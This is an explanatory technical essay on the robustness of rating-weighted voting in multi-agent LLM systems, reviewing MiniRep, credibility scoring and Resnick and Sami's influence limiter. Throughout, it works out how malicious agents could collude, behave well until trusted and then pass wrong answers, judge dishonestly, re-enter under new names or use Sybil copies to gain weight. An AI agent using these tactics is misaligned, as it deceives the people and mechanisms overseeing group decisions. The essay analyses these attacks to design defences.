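Discarding unlikely votes would do more harm in a group that uses ratings to set voting weights. A cutoff at an expected score of 0.7 corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. Suppose luck has put an agent 200 points above an equally skilled opponent. Elo relies on upsets to bring the overrated agent down, but the filter discards its losses to that opponent and keeps its wins, so their duels can only raise its rating.

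Votes can indirectly affect the ratings of models outside a duel only in systems that fit all results at once. Sparta Alignment and Stackelberg Alignment update only the two duellists' ratings after a duel, so a model that gives a false score in someone else's duel doesn't change its own rating. A batch fit is more stable because duel order doesn't affect it, but it lets every judge affect every rating, including its own.

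Small groups are easier to manipulate in one respect, because a dishonest judge doesn't have to wait for its target to appear. In Sparta, each model takes part in a fifth of the duels and judges the rest. But it is one of eight judges in each duel, while a visitor to Chatbot Arena decides a contest alone. Sparta's judges also have more at stake than those visitors, because they compete for the ratings they help decide.

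Cheating should be easier to detect among agents than on a website with many anonymous visitors, most of whom leave too few votes to analyse. Each of Sparta's ten models judges about 800 duels a round under a fixed identity, so the system can compare its scores with the others' and check whether it is harsher on close rivals. This would expose a single model that cheats fairly quickly, but several judges with the same bias would look normal when compared with one another.

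Recognising which model wrote a response may be harder in Sparta than in the realistic test. The 25 models in that test came from many developers and had distinct styles, while Sparta's ten share a base model and grow more alike in training. Stackelberg Alignment's groups mix models from different families, so a judge there would have more differences in style to use.

### Entering many times

An owner can also raise a rating by controlling which versions of a model stay in the competition. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, even if all the versions are equally good.

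An owner could gain voting weight by entering 27 equal agents and withdrawing all but the one with the highest rating. With a K-factor of 32, the Elo rating of an agent that meets accurately rated equals varies around its true level with a standard deviation of about 53 points. The highest of 27 independent ratings is on average two standard deviations, or about 105 points, above the true level. Under the exponential conversion, the remaining agent would have 1.8 times its proper weight. Elo's rule would remove half of the extra points in about 15 further duels, but the agent could judge many duels before then.

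Similarly, an agent can keep its rating too high by leaving and re-entering. Suppose newcomers start at 1500, and an agent that should be rated 1400 comes back under a new name whenever its rating drops to 1450. Whenever it judges, its rating is at least 50 points too high. Starting newcomers lower would remove the gain, but it would also underrate honest newcomers for a while.

Neither trick works in the two training systems, because the group's members stay the same throughout. A group that anyone can add agents to would need a way to tell when several agents belong to one owner. It could also withhold votes from newcomers until they have judged a set number of questions with known answers, so that a lucky run of duels isn't enough to gain influence.

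## Using a high rating to pass a wrong answer

An agent can earn its rating honestly and then use the resulting voting weight to push a wrong answer through. A better rating rule can correct ratings inflated by thrown duels or padded answers, but it can't prevent this misuse, because even an exact rating only describes past results. The agent may later change its behaviour, its owner may replace the model behind it, or an outsider may take control of it.

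### How much weight a coalition needs

Suppose three of ten agents agree on the same wrong answer and the other seven all give the right one. If the agents on each side have equal weights, the three win a weighted vote when each has more than 7/3 of an honest agent's weight. With ratings used directly as weights and honest agents rated 1,000, each attacker needs a rating of 2,334. With weights proportional to $10^{R/400}$, the condition is

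$$R_{\text{attacker}} - R_{\text{honest}} > 400 \log_{10}\tfrac{7}{3} \approx 147$$

so a lead of just over 147 points is enough.

| Attackers among ten agents | Rating needed with direct weights (honest agents at 1,000) | Lead needed with exponential weights | Expected score at that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,001 | 382 | 90% |
| 2 | 4,001 | 241 | 80% |
| 3 | 2,334 | 147 | 70% |
| 4 | 1,501 | 70 | 60% |

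Under exponential weights, three agents can outvote seven if each wins more than 70% of its duels against them, which a somewhat stronger model could do honestly. Direct weights are much safer here, because the three would need ratings more than 7/3 times those of the seven. A rating of 2,334 against 1,000 would be enough, but it implies odds of about 2,000 to one in a duel. This safety depends on where the rating scale starts. In the earlier example of two camps of judges, Sparta's printed formula took ratings from 110 and 90 to about 152 and 48 in two rounds, a ratio of more than three, which is enough for three agents to outvote seven.

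The attackers need a smaller rating lead when honest agents make mistakes. If two of the seven honest agents each give a different wrong answer that also differs from the attackers' answer, the attackers face five opponents and need a lead of 89 points. Leaving out low-rated agents can lower the required lead further. If only the seven highest-rated agents vote and the three attackers are among them, they face four honest agents and need a lead of 50 points.

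When a system averages scores, attackers may not need a rating lead. Suppose ten judges have equal weights, seven prefer the right answer by two points, and three score the wrong answer nine points higher. The wrong answer then wins by an average of 1.3 points. Using the weighted median of the judges' score gaps would fix this, because the attackers would again need more than half the total weight.

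### Behaving well until trusted

In an on-off attack, an agent behaves well until the system trusts it, then misuses that trust. Elo responds by lowering the agent's rating each time it loses a duel. Suppose three agents rated 1700 start giving wrong answers in a group whose honest members are rated 1500, and each attacker loses a duel for every wrong answer. The attackers can decide every vote until their leads fall below 147 points, which takes three losses each with a K-factor of 32 and eight with a K-factor of 10.

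Elo's rule can't stop an agent that attacks only occasionally. Suppose each attacker could win 80% of its duels against honest agents but deliberately loses one duel in ten by giving a wrong answer. It still wins 72%, so its rating settles about 164 points above the honest agents' ratings. Three such attackers can outvote seven honest agents indefinitely, even though the system detects every wrong answer and counts it as a loss. They could attack in up to one duel in eight before their win rate dropped to 70%. They can also choose which questions to attack, and every duel counts equally toward the rating.

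An attacker loses rating for passing a wrong answer only if the system finds out that the answer was wrong. If the group's own vote decides the duel, a successful attack counts as a win and raises the attackers' ratings. In Sparta Alignment and Stackelberg Alignment, an attacker can answer honestly and judge dishonestly throughout, without risking its rating.

### How MiniRep was tested

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of such attacks on LLM agents. Its system, also called MiniRep, is for multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question, may discuss it, and then combine their answers. Each test group had ten agents built from a pool of seven LLMs, and three of the ten were malicious.

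The groups worked through 100 tasks from each of three datasets. GoEmotions asks which emotions a short text expresses, MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval Pro asks for Python programs. Zhang and colleagues combined four mixes of strong and weak models, four choices of which agents were malicious, and seven types of attack, giving 112 attack conditions per dataset.

In three of the attack types, the attackers collude on a wrong answer. They all submit the same random one, search for the one likely to do the most damage, or give different arguments for the same false conclusion. In the on-off attack, they behave honestly for 30 tasks and then attack on every task. The adaptive attack also starts after 30 tasks, but only some of the attackers act at a time. In the remaining two types, they make a small change to an honest answer, such as swapping a plus for a minus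 or altering a boundary value in a program.

Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods. Plain majority voting counts all ten agents' votes equally, and a variant does the same with seven agents picked at random. The other five weight agents by their past results. Beta Reputation, for example, weights each agent by roughly the share of its past results that were good.

TrueSkill, a rating system for online games, is the method in the comparison most similar to Elo. It tracks each player's estimated skill, $\mu$, and the uncertainty of that estimate, $\sigma$. After each task, Zhang and colleagues ranked the ten agents by the estimated quality of their answers and updated the ratings from that ranking. An agent's voting weight grew exponentially with $\mu - 3\sigma$, so an agent had to be good and well tested to get a large vote. On this scale, where $\mu$ starts at 25,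 a lead of about 3.5 points would let three agents outvote seven. The TrueSkill method also excluded the three lowest-rated agents, so three highly rated attackers would need a lead of only about 1.2 points to outvote the remaining four.

The quality estimates came from a small LLM (1.5 billion parameters) that Zhang and colleagues had trained to predict whether an answer was right. The attackers therefore couldn't raise one another's ratings by voting, so the test was easier for TrueSkill than it would be in a system where agents judge their own group's duels.

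### What happened to TrueSkill

The table gives average scores in percent, first without attackers and then under attack. The best baseline may be a different method in each case.

| Task | Plain majority | TrueSkill | Best baseline | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, exact match | 18.50 / 10.71 | 20.50 / 17.79 | 21.50 / 19.59 | 21.75 / 21.16 |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42 / 27.89 | 35.56 / 33.61 | 36.42 / 34.87 | 34.42 / 33.94 |
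| MATH | 59.25 / 43.75 | 51.75 / 48.56 | 59.25 / 54.37 | 66.75 / 61.95 |
| HumanEval Pro | 79.50 / 51.75 | 77.50 / 71.01 | 79.50 / 77.92 | 77.75 / 78.15 |

Without attackers, plain majority voting was the best baseline on three of the four measures, and it also beat MiniRep on two of those. TrueSkill scored lowest of all eight methods on MATH, partly because it used only seven agents. Seven random agents with equal votes scored 56.25%, three points below the full majority. Choosing and weighting the seven by rating lowered the score by another 4.5 points, which is direct evidence that rating-based weights can make an honest group's answers worse.

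Under attack, majority voting lost 15.5 points on MATH and nearly 28 on HumanEval Pro, while TrueSkill lost 3.2 and 6.5. So using past results helped the group resist attackers, although TrueSkill was rarely the best way to use them. Beta Reputation did better under attack on all four measures.

The on-off attack shows TrueSkill's main weakness. Zhang and colleagues give detailed results for the attack on HumanEval Pro, with a group of seven strong and three weak agents. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved.

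| Attackers | Plain majority | TrueSkill | Beta Reputation | EigenTrust | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 77 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Agents on high-ranked models | 45 | 51 | 75 | 78 | 81 |
| First random choice | 46 | 64 | 76 | 81 | 82 |
| Second random choice | 45 | 56 | 75 | 79 | 82 |
| Agents on low-ranked models | 48 | 79 | 80 | 79 | 81 |

When the attackers ran on high-ranked models, TrueSkill's score fell from 77% to 51%, and 28 of the 70 tasks that followed the start of the attack went from solved to unsolved. The score didn't fall when the attackers ran on low-ranked models. This is consistent with the stronger attackers earning high ratings through honest success and then losing them too slowly.

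Under the same attacks and with the same feedback, Beta Reputation lost only four points in the worst case. Its weights are averages between 0 and 1, so the weights of two reasonably good agents can't differ much. TrueSkill's weights are exponential, which can give a few agents control of the vote. This probably explains much of the difference. Exponential Elo weights avoid the problem of where the scale starts, but they also make an earned lead more dangerous.

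The adaptive attack did much less damage. In the same group, TrueSkill scored 77% to 80% and majority voting scored 78% to 81%. But Zhang and colleagues chose the active attackers based on MiniRep's current state and used that plan against every method. An attack designed around TrueSkill's ratings might have done more harm.

### MiniRep's results

MiniRep did best on MATH, where it beat every baseline in 84 of the 112 attack conditions, including all 28 with seven strong agents and three weak ones. In groups of weak models, it averaged 35.7%, slightly below Beta Reputation's 36.0%.

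Most of MiniRep's advantage came from choosing better answers in general rather than from resisting attacks. Its lead on MATH was about 7.5 points both with and without attackers, and the attacks lowered its score by 4.8 points, compared with 0.9 for Beta Reputation. MiniRep used the small LLM to check the current answers before each vote, while the baselines received those quality estimates only afterwards.

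Results on the other datasets are mixed. Under attack on HumanEval Pro, MiniRep led by only 0.23 points, and Beta Reputation did better on GoEmotions when partial credit counted. In the eight on-off and adaptive conditions reported in detail for HumanEval Pro, MiniRep beat the best baseline five times, tied twice and lost once. It won by one to three tasks out of 100, which could easily be chance.

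Zhang and colleagues report point estimates without significance tests. The 112 conditions also reuse the same 100 tasks, so they are far from independent. The large differences, such as MiniRep's 30-point lead over TrueSkill in the worst on-off case, are much more convincing than the small ones. No independent group has yet published a confirmation of these differences, and MiniRep's designers also built the attacks and adapted the baselines.

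The agents didn't debate in these tests. Zhang and colleagues tested every voting rule on the same stored answers, which makes the comparison fair but gives attackers no chance to persuade other agents. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found that a single persuasive agent could lower a debating group's accuracy by 10–40%, and that adding more agents or more rounds of debate didn't reliably help. An attacker with almost no voting weight could therefore still get a wrong answer passed by persuading agents that have more.

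### Checking the answer before counting the vote

MiniRep's main defence is to adjust an agent's weight according to its current answer. Leaving out some extra penalties, the adjusted weight is

$$w = w_{\text{past}} \times e^{\,3(q - q_{\text{med}}) - 8r}$$

where $w_{\text{past}}$ is the weight the agent has earned, $q$ is the estimated quality of its current answer, $q_{\text{med}}$ is the group's median quality, and $r$ measures signs of manipulation. The quality estimate combines the small LLM's opinion, which normally counts for about three-quarters, with how well the answer agrees with the others.

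In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a problem asks for the centre of a circle. Seven agents correctly answer (3, −1), and three highly rated attackers answer (3, 1). Suppose each attacker has three times an honest agent's weight. Without the quality adjustment, the attackers would win 9 to 7. If the quality estimate for their answer is 0.5 below the median, the formula multiplies their weights by 0.22, so their total falls to 2.0 and the right answer wins. With exponential Elo weights, the same adjustment would raise the rating lead each attacker needs over the honest agents from 147 points to 408.

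The detector for malicious answers contributed less than this quality estimate. It flagged about 35% of malicious answers on MATH and only about 10% on HumanEval Pro. The small LLM gave low quality estimates to 98% of malicious MATH answers, but also to 45% of the others, some of which were honest mistakes. Two of the seven attack types changed answers in ways that neither the LLM nor the detector had been trained on, and MiniRep's scores on MATH were about the same under those attacks. This suggests that the method doesn't only recognise attacks it has already seen. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew how to fool the small LLM.

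They also didn't test MiniRep with each part removed in turn. A vote that used only the current quality estimates, without any past record, might have done almost as well on MATH. That is the main comparison missing for judging whether reputations are worth keeping.

### Capping clone groups

MiniRep also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. For a clone group of $m$ agents whose most heavily weighted member has weight $p$, the limit is

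$$p\,\big[1 + 0.15(\sqrt{m} - 1)\big]$$

Three clones with equal weights therefore count as 1.11 agents. To outvote seven honest agents on different models, each clone would need 6.3 times an honest agent's weight, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 320 points.

The cap helps only against attackers that share a model. Under the cap alone, seven honest agents on one model count as 1.25 agents, so three attackers on three different models could outvote them even without higher ratings. MiniRep reduces this risk by choosing voters from at least three clone groups where possible, but it can't do so if the honest agents all run on the same model.

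A cap also can't correct for clones unless their similarity is recorded, and the same is true of honest judges that share errors. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry supplies this information, but an owner could give a false model name, or train one model into several versions that make the same mistakes under different names.

### Remembering suspicious behaviour

MiniRep's third defence is to keep a record of detected attacks. After the detector flags an agent, the system reduces that agent's weight to a fiftieth or less for at least the next three tasks. The record of suspicious behaviour fades as the agent gives valid answers that the detector doesn't flag, and fades faster after more than three such answers in a row.

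Its measure of recent quality also falls faster than it rises. A bad answer moves this measure 30% of the way towards the new result, while a good answer moves it only 8%. After one bad answer, an agent needs about eight good ones to recover half of what it lost. Under Elo's rule, by contrast, a win against an equal opponent almost cancels a loss to one. The slow recovery penalizes occasional attacks more, but it also penalizes an honest agent longer for a mistake. On MATH, the detector flagged about 9% of answers that weren't part of an attack.

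### Credibility scoring

MiniRep's tests always had more honest agents than attackers. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) tested groups in which attackers were the majority. Most groups had two honest agents and three told to introduce subtle errors.

Each agent starts with the same credibility score, for example 0.5. After the group answers a question, an LLM judge compares the answer with a known correct one and gives a reward $r$ between −1 and 1. The system then estimates how much each agent contributed to the answer and changes its credibility $C_i$ as follows:

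$$C_i \leftarrow C_i\,(1 + \eta\, c_i\, r)$$

Here $c_i$ is the agent's share of the contribution and $\eta$ sets how far one result can move the score. If the answer was wrong, the scores of the agents that contributed most to it fall the most.

When agents don't communicate, the system can calculate each agent's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages how much the reward changes when the agent's answer is added to each possible subset of the others. When agents do communicate, removing one would change what the others say, so the system would have to rerun the discussion for every subset. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead have an LLM judge read the discussion and divide the credit among the agents.

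The worked examples don't quite match the printed formula. After a wrong answer, agents with no contribution gained about 2%, agents with a contribution of 0.4 lost about 2%, and an agent with an average contribution of 0.2 stayed the same. These changes would fit a rule that first subtracts the average contribution, with $\eta$ at about 0.1. Under that rule, two honest agents that contributed nothing to the wrong answers would outvote three equal attackers only after 13 such answers.

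The judge can also divide blame wrongly. In one example, an agent argued throughout for the wrong option that the group chose. The judge rated its contribution as only average, so it kept the highest credibility score of the five agents.

Credibility scores usually improved accuracy. The table shows results for groups in which an LLM coordinator wrote the final answer, with and without access to the scores.

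| Model | School mathematics, without / with scores | Exam questions, without / with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 39.5% / 47.5% | 20.5% / 35.5% |
| Mistral (7B) | 6.0% / 12.0% | 12.0% / 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 65.0% / 75.5% | 17.5% / 43.0% |

A simple majority vote did better than credibility scoring on the school mathematics problems, even though most of the agents were attackers. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that attackers sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, so these groups are a weak test of a determined hostile majority. On the exam questions, accuracy with credibility scores stayed at about 31% with one to four attackers among the five agents. Random guessing would score about 25% on questions with four options.

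The method depends heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, with the much smaller Llama 3.2 reduced Qwen's accuracy on the mathematics problems by 54%. On 50 programming tasks, GPT-4o mini often accepted programs that didn't work, and the group with credibility scores solved only 12% or 16% of the tasks, compared with 32% for one agent working before any discussion. A stronger judge might fix this, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then be simpler to let that judge do the task.

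These tests don't cover the on-off attack, because the attackers were hostile from the first question. An agent could earn credibility while the judge has correct answers to check against, then misuse it on questions where nobody knows the answer.

### When one owner has many agents

All these defences assume that an attacker can't add more agents. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur described this problem for networks of computers that share work without a central operator. Such networks give several computers the same job so that one faulty computer can't do much harm. But if one attacker pretends to be many computers, the extra checks all come from the same source. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

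According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but someone must make sure that each owner gets only one identity. This is harder than issuing each agent a password, since in practice it requires manual or in-person checks, which may be expensive. For AI agents, the limit must apply to owners because one owner can run any number of copies of a model.

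The number of copies an attacker needs depends on the starting rating. Suppose ten established agents are rated 1500. If newcomers also start at 1500, eleven of them can immediately outvote the established agents. If newcomers start at 1100, the attacker needs 14 under direct weights and 101 under exponential weights. A lower starting rating therefore makes the attack harder, but enough newcomers can still win as long as each has some weight.

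Refusing newcomers a vote doesn't fully solve this, because they can still lose duels on purpose to raise another agent's rating. With a K-factor of 32, an agent that starts at 1500 and beats 12 newcomers also rated 1500 gains 151 points. Three agents that do this could outvote seven honest agents rated 1500, even if the losing newcomers never vote. If newcomers start at 1100, the same 12 wins add only about 32 points. Random matchmaking also helps, because the attacker can't be sure which agents will meet.

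### Limiting what fake identities can do

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed the influence limiter in 2007 for recommender systems, which predict what people will like from other people's ratings. An attacker may create many fake accounts, or shills, to promote a product. The influence limiter caps the total damage these accounts can do instead of trying to detect them.

The method takes the raters one at a time. Suppose the current prediction is $p$ and the next rater reports $q$. A rater with reputation $R$ can move the prediction only part of the way:

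$$p' = (1-\beta)\,p + \beta\,q, \qquad \beta = \min(1, R)$$

When the true outcome becomes known, the system compares the squared errors of $p$ and $q$. The rater's reputation rises by $\beta$ times the difference if $q$ had the smaller error, and falls by the same amount if $q$ had the larger one.

This limits the harm a rater can do. Because squared error is convex, the new prediction $p'$ improves on $p$ by at least as much as the rater's reputation rises, and gets worse by no more than its reputation falls. Reputation can't become negative, so a rater's total net damage can't exceed its starting reputation. If $n$ fake raters each start with reputation $R_0$, their combined damage is at most $nR_0$. With a starting reputation of 0.001, 100 fake raters can add at most 0.1 to the total squared error, while a single completely wrong prediction made with certainty has a squared error of 1.

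The limit is useful only if the designer can cap the number of fake identities. An attacker with unlimited identities can do unlimited damage, unless newcomers start with zero reputation. But under this rule a rater with zero reputation has no influence and can never earn any, so honest newcomers are shut out too.

The protection also limits honest raters, whose reports have little influence at first. Suppose an honest rater's report would improve each prediction by 0.1. The rater's reputation then grows by 10% with each known outcome, and takes 73 outcomes to rise from 0.001 to 1, where its reports have full influence. To protect against ten times as many fake raters, the designer has to lower the starting reputation to 0.0001, which adds about 24 outcomes to the wait.

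The loss of genuine information therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of fakes. A research summary from IGERT, a US graduate training programme, reports that Resnick and Sami later proved this loss unavoidable. Any recommender algorithm that is robust against $n$ shills must, in the worst case, discard about $\log n$ information from each genuine rater. Fakes have a similar effect on the weighted majority algorithm. If the best judge makes 10 mistakes, adding 990 judges to a group of 10 raises the limit on the group's mistakes from 32 to 48, even if all the newcomers are fake.

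Like the weighted majority algorithm, the influence limiter works only if the system eventually learns the true outcomes. A recommender system can wait to see whether a person liked a film, but perhaps nobody will ever check an agent's open-ended answer.

The influence limiter also doesn't prevent an on-off attack, in which a rater builds up a large reputation by improving many predictions and then uses it to ruin one. The rater's net damage stays within the limit, but the harm can still be serious if the good predictions concerned trivial questions and the ruined one concerned an important question. A designer who knows the stakes beforehand can multiply each gain and loss by the question's importance. An agent would then need to do as much good as the harm it could later cause, apart from its small starting reputation.
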